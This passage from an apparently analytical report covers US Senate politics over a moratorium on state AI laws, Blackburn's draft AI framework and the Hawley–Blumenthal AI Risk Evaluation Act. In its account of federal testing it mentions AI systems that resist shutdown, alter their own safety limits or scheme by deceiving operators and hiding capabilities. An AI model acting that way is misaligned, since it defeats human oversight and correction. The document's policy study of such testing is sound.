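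On 26 June NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a letter expressing the "strong opposition" of states, cities and counties. Another letter, on 27 June, did more political damage. Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to take the moratorium out of the bill. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, and the governors were careful not to quarrel with him. They praised the bill, endorsed his "vision of American AI dominance" and conceded that the United States was competing with China. But they accused Congress of "burying" the provision without public debate. They cited Arkansas's laws on sexually explicit AI images and on people's likenesses, and Utah's rule that people must be told when they are dealing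 with an AI.

Many Republican-run states had AI laws that they did not want to lose, as Axios noted in *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 represented a state whose governor had signed, so a vote for the moratorium would have put them on record against a governor of their own party.

### The search for 51 votes

The moratorium was already in the Senate's bill, so opponents had to pass an amendment to remove it. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republican votes. During the long session on the bill, three Democratic amendments failed 50–50. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) lists them as amendments on school vouchers, aviation safety and the White House budget office.

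The Texas Tribune named four senators as the most ardent Republican opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Hawley had been among the first to attack the moratorium, and on 24 June he vowed on Steve Bannon's *War Room* that senators would remove it on the floor if negotiators could not get it out of the bill. Blackburn wrote to Thune the next day, and Hawley also signed the letter. Paul told the Tribune that he would support an amendment if somebody offered one. John Cornyn, the other senator from Texas, had "been concerned" about the effect on his state's new AI law, but he was also reluctant to see federal AI regulation and did not commit himself. Even with all four Republicans, opponents needed every Democrat, and the Tribune reported only that "most" Democrats were on board.

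House and Senate leaders and the White House still backed Cruz on the moratorium, which was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, said in a statement released by the Senate Commerce Committee that a patchwork of state laws would "strangle innovation & crush startups". Speaker Johnson warned of national security implications if fifty states over-regulated AI.

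Cruz also appealed to conservative grievances about speech, but to defend the moratorium. In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation on 28 June, he complained that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination "turns AI into the left's DEI police". He said that any Republican who voted to strip the moratorium was voting for "the DEI speech police" and would surrender the AI race to China. He imagined a chatbot answering a request for directions to a supermarket with advice on a child's sex transition. Asked what he would do if he lost, he said that few Republicans would be "eager to defy President Trump".

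Blackburn had by then proposed a two-year pause, and Cruz had rejected it. On 29 June they agreed on a five-year pause, with a list of laws protecting children and people's likenesses that states could supposedly keep enforcing. If Blackburn kept to the deal, the likely votes to strike the moratorium would fall to 50, one too few. Cruz said later that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

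### The day the deal collapsed

On the morning of Monday, 30 June, both sides thought Cruz had won. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts its author's remark that day that the "AI safety ecosystem" kept "losing every single major policy fight". Bannon also thought the matter was settled, because he assumed that if Blackburn could accept the compromise, so could the populist right.

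At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the conservative Article III Project, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original" and that they had to kill it. They attacked it on air for hours as "AI amnesty", borrowing the right's usual word for letting illegal immigrants stay. According to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis told viewers that the compromise would benefit "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged them to call their senators.

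Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people contacted senators' offices a total of 9,000 times. Nobody else has published a count. If the number is right and every contact went to a Republican, each Republican office heard from the *War Room* audience an average of about 170 times. That would have been enough for staff to notice, but hardly enough to overwhelm a senator's switchboard.

When Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he promised her the audience's support and said, "You do what you have to do, but don't think you have to compromise." Meanwhile, Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to delete the provision, and Cantwell's staff circulated criticism of the deal from more than a dozen organisations. One of them, a coalition of over 130 groups, agreed with Arnold and Bullock that the clause against undue burdens would undo most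 of the new exemptions.

By 2 p.m. Republican lobbyists had heard that Blackburn might turn against the deal. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on *War Room* that she had. A Republican aide told reporters that he was wrong. At 8 p.m. Blackburn confirmed it, calling the provision "not acceptable", and an hour later she and Cantwell filed amendment 2814 to delete it. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, signed on that evening. The Congressional Record (2025) also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another Republican, as a cosponsor.

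Trump could still have saved the moratorium by telling Republicans to vote for it. Davis says he texted the president and urged him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. He told Nguyen that he had asked "the key people in the Trump administration" why they would want to help "AI oligarchs" who hated them. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., but none came. Only Davis has described his messages. Trump also had another reason to keep quiet, because he wanted the whole bill passed by 4 July and a fight over one provision could only delay it.

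Accounts differ on how much Bannon influenced Blackburn's decision. Her office denied that he had talked her out of the compromise, but Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, said it had "basically" happened as the two men described. Bannon knew about her decision two hours before she announced it, which shows that he was close to her when she decided but not what she would have done without him.

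Blackburn gave a different reason on the Senate floor, citing "problems with the language". She said she regretted not finding a compromise that protected the governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members who had objected. They included Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, who had signed the governors' letter, and its attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who had warned before the deal that the moratorium's broad definitions put the ELVIS Act at risk. The most likely explanation is that state officials and children's groups had already made the deal hard for Blackburn to defend at home, and that Bannon and Davis assured her the populist right would support her if she dropped it.

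### Roll call 363

The Senate had planned votes on both the Blackburn–Cruz compromise and Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, whose operative text read "Strike section 40012." In a speech that began at 4:04 on Tuesday morning, Cruz complained that his deal would have "passed easily" if "the other side" had not backed out a couple of hours earlier, according to the Congressional Record (2025). He blamed "outside interests" and left-wing groups that wanted to use state laws to "mandate woke AI". He said those who hated the moratorium included Communist China, California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "transgender groups".

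Brown and O'Brien pointed out that Cruz left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators. The omission is understandable, because the charge of seeking woke AI was plausible against California Democrats but would not have been credible against Sanders, the Heritage Foundation or Steve Bannon.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote. In a voice vote, senators call out "aye" or "no" together, and their individual votes are not recorded. The Senate passed two other amendments that way within about an hour. Blackburn made her case for the states and asked for a recorded vote. The roll call started at 4:09 and ended fifteen minutes later at 99 to 1.

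Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced his retirement that weekend, cast the only vote to keep it. Tillis was also one of three Republicans who voted against the whole bill, which passed at 12:02 p.m. that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

### What the opponents objected to

The table counts the reasons opponents gave for wanting the moratorium gone, using two sets of statements. The first comes from seven opponents on the right: Greene, the seventeen governors (counted once), Paxton, Skrmetti, Blackburn, Davis and Bannon. The second is the thirteen statements about the compromise collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, mostly from consumer groups, children's groups and unions. The count is rough because most of the statements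 are short and some gave several reasons.

| Reason | Opponents on the right (of 7) | Organisations (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| States' power to make and enforce their own laws | 6 | 6 |
| Children's safety | 4 | 5 |
| Artists, copyright or personal likeness | 4 | 1 |
| Distrust of Big Tech | 4 | 4 |
| Tech companies' treatment of conservatives | 2 | 0 |
| Jobs | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |

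States' rights was the most common argument against the moratorium because it appealed to people with different views on AI regulation. A governor could use it without endorsing any particular AI law, and conservatives who disliked regulation could join Democrats who wanted more of it. Paxton told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state". Greene objected to "destroying federalism". Supporters replied that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. This is true, but it did not help senators justify a ten-year delay of state laws to their governors.

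The campaign's most concrete cases concerned children's safety. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, joined other bereaved parents in appealing to the Senate. She wrote that the moratorium would be "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Artists mattered mainly because country music is a large industry in Tennessee, and Cruz needed the vote of Blackburn, a senator from that state.

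Distrust of Big Tech best explains why conservatives fought each other over the moratorium. Thierer, who had invented the moratorium, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor". Much of that animus came from the social media disputes that had also produced the censorship charge against AI safety. The Associated Press reported that conservatives who believed platforms had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections did not want to give tech companies a free pass on AI. Davis warned that the "AI oligarchs" would "cancel conservatives". Senator Marsha Blackburn said in a statement from her office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), that the provision could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

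Both sides appealed to the same fear of censorship. Cruz expected Democratic states to force political opinions into AI systems, while Davis and Blackburn expected the companies to do it on their own if nobody could regulate them. Conservatives had reason to side with Davis if they blamed the platforms for what happened in 2021, and with Cruz if they blamed government. The grievance did not push the party in one direction, which suggests that the backlash against censorship does not always work against AI regulation.

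Jobs came up less often in the debate than they would a year later. The governors wrote that AI would "significantly alter our industries, jobs, and ways of life", and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents 40,000 workers, opposed any bar on state laws against automation. The state legislators had also mentioned job losses.

None of these twenty statements mentioned weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control, though a few came close. Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and that tying states' hands was "potentially dangerous". Skrmetti worried about "as-yet unknown future challenges", and Paxton called AI "powerful and potentially dangerous". These remarks could reflect concern about catastrophic risk, but they would fit almost any worry about an unfamiliar technology.

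Catastrophic risk came up elsewhere in the campaign. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit led by the Texas campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, prepared advertisements for conservative audiences on Fox News streaming and Newsmax, aimed especially at Washington. They were meant to remind viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had expressed alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue". Nobody has shown that the advertisements changed a vote. The Alliance's spokeswoman, Peyton Hornberger, told Woolf that AI sceptics have "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and long-term existential threats, and that state policy mostly dealt with the former.

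People who worried about catastrophic risk also tended to cite states' rights when they argued against the moratorium. Steinhauser told the Tribune that states had a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation spoke of "workforce concerns, or online safety". This was sensible lobbying, because Republican senators already cared about those subjects, and it worked. The vote preserved states' freedom to pass laws on frontier models, including New York's RAISE Act, although hardly anyone in the Senate debate had defended such laws. The vote is therefore very weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk among Republicans.

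### What the margin measured

The roll call is almost useless for judging how many senators wanted to keep the moratorium. By 4 a.m. the compromise had collapsed, its Republican sponsor had disowned it, and its author had proposed removing the moratorium without a recorded vote. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied against the moratorium, told Woolf that everyone had "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Because the provision was going to lose anyway, a Republican who voted to keep it would have gained nothing from the industry and would have given an opponent material for an advertisement about children and chatbots. Tillis did not face that risk because he was not running again.

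Party leaders also had a reason to want the moratorium removed. The bill still had to return to the House, where Greene had promised to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the provision eliminated "a major sticking point" for some conservatives.

Senators' public commitments give a better estimate of the real division than the 99–1 vote does. Nguyen counts Blackburn, Hawley and Paul with the 47 Democrats to reach 50–50, and Collins then made it 51–49 against the moratorium. That count omits Ron Johnson, whom both the Tribune and Woolf list among the rebels, and Murkowski, who cosponsored the amendment. Adding them makes it 53–47, about the result of an ordinary contested vote in this Senate with a handful of defections.

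| Situation | Likely votes to strike | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn keeps to the deal | 50: 47 Democrats, Hawley, Paul, Johnson | Moratorium survives on a tie |
| Blackburn withdraws | 51: the same, plus Blackburn | Moratorium falls by one vote |
| Collins and Murkowski join | 53 | Moratorium falls |
| Recorded vote after Cruz gives up | 99 | Moratorium falls |

The estimate could be off by a few votes. Murkowski may have joined only once the outcome was clear, and Johnson might have accepted the five-year version. Cornyn could have been a fifty-fourth vote. The count also assumes that every Democrat would have voted to strike in a close contest, as all of them eventually did. But it leaves out Republicans who had not declared a position. Some of the 32 from states whose governors had signed the letter probably disliked the moratorium and kept quiet because the White House wanted it.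 Cruz's remark that many colleagues would rather not vote also suggests this.

Even so, Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily is hard to believe. Even with Blackburn on his side, the likely count was 50–50, which would have saved the moratorium only because an amendment to remove it fails on a tie. He would have lost if either Collins or Murkowski had joined the rebels. Because the Senate was so evenly split, Blackburn's vote was pivotal, and an effort by two broadcasters and a few thousand callers could matter. If Cruz had started with 56 votes, the moratorium would have survived even if Bannon had won Blackburn over.

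Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the battles that began the American Revolution. The populists had persuaded perhaps six Republican senators, of whom Collins and Murkowski were moderates with no tie to *War Room*. The other Republicans followed once they had no reason left to resist, so Nguyen overstates the populists' power by treating all 52 Republican votes to strike as a display of it. Bannon and Davis can more fairly take credit for Trump's silence, if Davis's account of it is right. The White House had got its way with Republicans on most of the bill, but it made no effort at the end to save a provision that its own AI adviser wanted.

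Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes an originator of the moratorium who called the defeat "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy". It was a large loss for companies used to winning in Congress, but the moratorium's opponents agreed on very little beyond disliking it. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in remarks the institute published that it was "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want".

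Blackburn had not ruled out overriding state laws, but she wanted Congress to pass its own legislation first. She said in her statement that states had to be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a framework for online privacy. She later put that condition into her own bill. Paxton also supported a federal law, but she told the Associated Press that it should be limited, with clear guardrails on national security and interstate commerce, and should leave everything else to the states.

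## Marsha Blackburn: child safety, artists and political bias in one bill

Less than nine months after the moratorium vote, Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill covering children, musicians, political bias in chatbots and the loss of human control over AI. It combined technical safety with disputes about speech, which Dean Ball and Jon Askonas had talked of separating. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, who had helped Blackburn defeat the moratorium, endorsed the bill's outline.

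### Her record

Two of Blackburn's causes have little to do with ideology. Nashville's musicians gave her an early reason to worry about cloned voices, and her NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. According to The Washington Times (2026), KOSA passed the Senate 91 to 3 in the previous Congress and then stalled in the House, partly over that duty of care. Meta lobbied against the bill, and House Republicans have since floated a version without the duty.

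Her third cause is the treatment of conservatives. "We all know the chatbots and AI, they're biased against conservatives," she told The Washington Times. In an October 2025 letter to Google's chief executive, she complained that the company's Gemma model had generated a false rape allegation against her, and Google then removed Gemma from its AI Studio website. She treats defamation and bias as one problem, but anyone can check whether an accusation was ever made, while identifying bias requires someone to decide what an unbiased answer would be. A model that fabricates crimes is also faulty whether or not it is politically biased.

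Blackburn's slogan for all this is the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

### From defeating preemption to proposing it

Blackburn wanted Congress to legislate before it overrode state laws, and had supported preemption on those terms for years. She says she and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat then also in the House, filed an online privacy bill in 2012 that would have overridden state law and made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the only regulator.

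After the vote she discussed a national framework with Trump, who told her to work on it with David Sacks, one of the moratorium's main advocates, and she did. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, in which he also asked Congress for a national standard that would protect children, copyright and communities and prevent censorship. The Washington Times thought the resemblance to her four Cs was no coincidence.

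Blackburn's Senate office released her outline on 19 December 2025 in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft text followed on 18 March 2026. In both announcements she praised Trump for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". The praise overlooked his own advisers' lobbying for the "amnesty", but it let her back a national rulebook without disowning her vote. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, saw the bundle of protections as a way to overcome earlier resistance to preemption, including from Republicans.

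The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act's name is an acronym for a long title about eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", but the March text would preempt little state law. On children's safety, it would override only state laws that conflict with the federal one, and states could protect minors more strictly. State chatbot laws would survive if they protect users at least as well as the federal law does. The preemption is strongest on likeness, where the draft would replace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works but spare laws that exist on the day before enactment, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

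A final clause protects every "generally applicable law", without the condition about undue burdens that had spoiled Blackburn's deal with Cruz. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concluded in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) that this clause may leave states substantial room to regulate, despite the stated goal of one federal rulebook.

The December outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would have overridden state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The March draft has no such clause, so New York's RAISE Act would stand unless it directly conflicted with a federal requirement.

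### What the draft would regulate

The table follows the March text, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. The last column covers AI output only, so a provision can affect human speech and still get a "no".

| Subject | Main provision | Does it regulate what AI systems say? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty of care | Chatbot developers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users; the FTC sets minimum safeguards | Yes, in effect, because chatbots harm users mostly through their answers |
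| Children on platforms | KOSA's duty of care, parental controls and limits on features that encourage compulsive use | Mostly no; it deals with platform design |
| Children and chatbots | Age checks for all users, no AI companions for under-18s, and fines over chatbots that encourage suicide or draw minors into sexual conduct | Yes, directly |
| Likeness | Liability for unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for news, satire and parody | Yes, when the output imitates a real person |
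| Section 230 | Repeal, two years after enactment | No, but it would change how platforms treat users' posts |
| Product liability | People may sue developers over defective AI | Partly; harm includes "reputational injury" as well as death and damage to property |
| Political bias | Yearly outside audits of "high-risk" systems; federal agencies may buy only "unbiased" language models | Yes, where the system produces speech |
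| Catastrophic risk | Compulsory participation in an Energy Department testing programme | No |
| Preemption | Overrides some state law, mainly on likeness | Only by replacing state rules about replicas |

Several of these rules are easy to defend. The draft requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine at the start of every conversation and every 30 minutes after that. This is a rule about speech, but few conservatives or liberals would call it censorship. The liability title would let someone in Blackburn's position bring a federal lawsuit over an invented crime, without requiring an official to judge anyone's politics.

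The duty of care for chatbots is riskier. KOSA forbids officials to enforce its duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. The chatbot duty has no such limit, and the title of the bill that contains it does not define "harm". A future FTC could decide that misinformation harms users and write minimum safeguards against it. Conservatives had accused the Biden administration of wanting that kind of power over AI. Blackburn's bill would come close to creating it, although one of the bill's stated purposes is to "stop censorship".

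Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and from many over what the sites remove. In December, Blackburn proposed to narrow it, mainly by denying protection to platforms that deliberately facilitate criminal content. By March she wanted to repeal it. Many conservatives think the law protects biased moderators. Yet repeal could lead to more of the moderation that conservatives objected to in 2021, because a platform that faces lawsuits over its users' posts has a reason to delete more of them.

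### Audits for political bias

The demand for political neutrality appears twice in the draft. One title would write the July 2025 order against "woke AI" into law. Another would make providers of high-risk AI systems pay for a yearly independent audit to detect "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation", and send the results to the FTC.

The December outline proposed audits for discrimination on any protected characteristic, "including political affiliation". The March text limits the audits to political affiliation, although its heading is still "Bias mitigation and equity". It also requires large AI companies to give all their staff a yearly ethics course with a curriculum set by the FTC, a type of compulsory training that conservatives have opposed for years.

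Blackburn's draft would require an annual audit for political bias, which is itself a bias mandate, although Davis's endorsement praised the bill for pushing back on "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates". The requirement resembles the Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that Cruz had attacked, with conservatives as the protected group. Davis could reply that the Colorado law pressures developers to change truthful outputs, while Blackburn's auditors would only look for unequal treatment. That distinction works in easy cases, such as a chatbot that will write a poem praising one party's president but not the other's, but it fails when politics and fact overlap. If a chatbot's answer is that Trump lost the 2020 election, the auditor must decide whether the answer is accurate or discriminates against a viewpoint, and the draft doesn't explain how.

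In Mondaq's *The Trump America AI Act*, lawyers reviewing the December outline also asked who would conduct the audits and how. The answer matters because the FTC would decide which systems count as high-risk, and presidents choose its commissioners, so a Democratic FTC would inherit the same audits and ethics course.

As drafted, the audit requirement is weaker than the slogan about protecting conservatives suggests. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on where a company uses it, and the examples given are education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Software that screens job applicants would surely qualify, but a general chatbot, the kind of system Blackburn complained about, might not. The title penalizes companies for failing to conduct or report an audit, but sets no penalty for a bad result.

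Even so, the proposal shows that some populists want federal rules about political speech. Cruz wanted to keep progressive politics out of AI by stopping the states from regulating it. Blackburn and Davis want federal rules that favour neutrality as they understand it. To them, "censorship" means bad rules, or rules in the wrong hands, so a promise of fewer rules would not satisfy them. A safety bill that avoids speech would remove one conservative objection, but it would also leave out something these conservatives want.

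### Catastrophic risk as a minor part

The December outline contained four proposals on the most capable AI systems. Large frontier developers would have had to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, which would also have taken anonymous reports of safety incidents. A new Federal AI Safety Institute would have tested models for cybersecurity and biological risks. Its name would have restored the word "safety", which Howard Lutnick had removed from the existing institute's name six months earlier. Companies pursuing artificial general intelligence would have had to send the new institute a progress report every year. Only the fourth proposal, the Energy Department testing programme, remained in the March draft, which also authorises Lutnick's CAISI under its new name.

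The testing title closely follows a bill by Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must join a testing programme and hand over what the department requests, but the draft doesn't explicitly require their models to pass. Developers that refuse to join, or that deploy a system without joining, face fines of at least $1 million a day. The tests look for loss of control, weapons use by adversaries, threats to infrastructure and attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators.

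This title is nearly free of speech policy. It has its own department and definitions, and it doesn't mention bias or misinformation. The one vague phrase is in the list of incidents to test for, which includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An ambitious official could stretch that to cover a chatbot's politics. If Congress deleted that phrase, it could enact the title as a separate law whose text met the strictest standard of separation. By putting the two subjects in one package, Blackburn also linked them in its coalition and in how the public would see it.

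She hardly used catastrophic risk to promote the package. Her December announcement described the four Cs at length and mentioned none of the four proposals. The March release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the testing programme one bullet point under "Protecting Communities", next to layoffs and electricity prices. Some of her allies cared more about the risk. Joe Allen, who covers technology for *War Room*, welcomed the bill as a blast shield against an "AI time bomb" in *The AMERICA Act* on joebot.xyz, although he promised in the subtitle to "bring tech bros to heel". Blackburn was willing to include a serious testing requirement, but there is little sign that she thought it would win her votes.

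### Objections and answers

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, dismissed the draft as a "mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech". In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (2026), Omaar objected that it collected many heavy-handed ideas that would hold back innovation. Industry also had reason to dislike the draft because it offered companies less preemption and far more rules than the White House framework released two days later. *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes that framework as combining broad preemption with light-touch regulation.

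Blackburn agrees that technology policy "has to be light touch". That is hard to reconcile with her bill, which runs to nearly 300 pages and would also make it an infringement to train AI on copyrighted works without authorisation. She defends the duty of care more convincingly, telling The Washington Times that it would be contentious again but that the law would have no teeth without it. A duty that companies cannot be made to honour would indeed add little to their existing promises. She described the draft as a "first stab" and expected others to pick it apart and move pieces into different bills.

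Civil libertarians object most to the age checks. Every chatbot user would need an account, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age with a government identity document or something similarly reliable. The New American, a magazine linked to the far-right John Birch Society, warned of "identity-gated access" and continuous monitoring in *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control*. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that free-speech groups objected in June 2026, when the White House offered Congress a deal that included KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification in return for preemption. Blackburn's draft requires companies to encrypt age data, bars them from selling or sharing it, and lets them keep it only as long as necessary. These limits reduce the danger of leaks and misuse, but adults would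 still be unable to use a chatbot anonymously.

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk may doubt the bill for a different reason. The March draft ties its testing programme to a package that also takes on social media companies, AI developers and many of the Silicon Valley companies that oppose copyright lawyers. Each of them has a reason to try to kill the whole bill, whatever it thinks of testing. Blackburn could answer that the package also brings allies. The Authors Guild, which has no particular interest in loss of control of AI, welcomed the draft in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, an April 2026 release from her office. But the White House's June offer suggests which parts had bargaining value. It included age checks and two of Blackburn's own bills, and Stan did not list frontier testing among its terms.

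### Where the bill stands

Congress has not passed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and Blackburn does not appear to have formally introduced it. The published text leaves the bill number blank, and her office was still calling it a discussion draft in April 2026. By September it was competing with dozens of other AI bills in Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Late that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

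Blackburn blamed Democrats in a September interview about AI regulation and data centres, Fox Business' *Democrats do not want to give GOP, Trump 'a win'* (2026). Partisanship may have played a part, but much of her draft came from Democrats. PYMNTS traced sections of it to bills by Maria Cantwell and Chris Coons. KOSA had run into trouble over the duty of care in the House, which Republicans controlled.

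Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee in November 2026 and must resign from the Senate to take office (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so another senator would have to take up the draft or, as she predicted, reuse parts of it. As governor, she will be signing the kind of state laws that the moratorium would have blocked.

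## Josh Hawley: federal testing of the most powerful AI systems

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, a bill devoted to catastrophic risk. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to open them to federal testing. Marsha Blackburn's testing title later followed it closely. The bill has no rules about children, musicians or political bias, although Hawley has proposed other laws on children and bias. He is the clearest case of a populist who backs a law against catastrophic risk, and he holds the usual conservative grievances about Big Tech as strongly as anyone in the Senate.

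### What the bill requires

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for commercial use, if the system is trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company is covered as soon as it takes steps to begin a training run of that size.

That threshold measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a dangerous model could fall outside the programme. The drafters anticipated this and told the Energy Department to plan for improvements in "algorithmic efficiency". But the energy secretary can only propose a new definition, which takes effect if Congress approves it by joint resolution. This protects companies from an ambitious official, but it means Congress must act whenever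 technical progress makes the definition outdated.

The tests would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill counts the following as incidents, along with any attempt at one of them:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government turns the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
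- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, which means that the system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do

Most of this concerns catastrophic risk. The clause on weapons is oddly narrow because it may not cover an amateur making a pathogen at home, who is not clearly an adversary of the government.

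The definition of loss of control is too broad. It lists seven alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. A system qualifies if it resists being shut down, alters its own safety limits without permission, or "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The last of these would include a customer-service chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200. Only one of the seven alternatives mentions harm to humanity. In S. 2938 the definition only determines what the Energy Department measures, so the likely result is some useless data. The fault would be serious if the definition could trigger a fine or a recall.

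The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would "offer standardized and classified testing". This would include attacks by "red teams", experts with skills comparable to those of real attackers who try to make a system misbehave. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, its training data, details of how it built the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). CAISI, which works through voluntary agreements, can't demand these materials.

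Nobody may deploy a covered system without taking part in the programme and supplying what the department requests. "Deploy" means giving access to anyone outside the company, whether by selling the system or by releasing it free as open-source software. Violators face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill would also require the energy secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and to update it every year. The plan would have to recommend certification procedures, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the hardware that AI runs on. The programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

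### One developer's path through the programme

Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 March, just as a company in Texas began training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The bill covers the company from the start. By the end of May the Energy Department has a testing programme, and in July it asks for the model's weights and training data, which the company supplies. Government testers find that the model conceals some of its abilities and can break into a water utility's control network. They send the company a report and recommend ways to contain the model.

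In September the company releases the model anyway, unchanged. Under the text, this is legal because the company took part and gave the department what it asked for, and no clause makes the release depend on the results. The following February, the findings go into the energy secretary's plan, and Congress can decide whether to write a law that would have stopped the release.

If the company had refused to hand over the weights, it would have owed at least $30 million after 30 days. Releasing the model during that time would also have broken the ban on deployment, and the bill is unclear about whether that would bring a second fine.

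Some early reports described a stricter bill, one requiring pre-release approval, in which the government tests and clears a frontier model before its developer deploys it. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said developers could not release a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* was more accurate, saying that developers submit systems for testing and the department produces data to guide Congress.

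The confusion is partly understandable. The bill never defines "participate", so a demanding energy secretary might insist that a company has not participated until the tests are over, which would force it to wait for an unknown length of time. A company could answer that the programme's job is to "offer" tests, which does not sound compulsory. Hawley and Blumenthal had also proposed stricter rules before. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a press release from Hawley's office, mentions that the two published a framework of AI guardrails in the previous Congress. That framework, from September 2023, called for an independent body to license the developers of advanced models, whereas S. 2938 asks the Energy Department to study licensing.

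### Speech, in the bill and in Hawley's record

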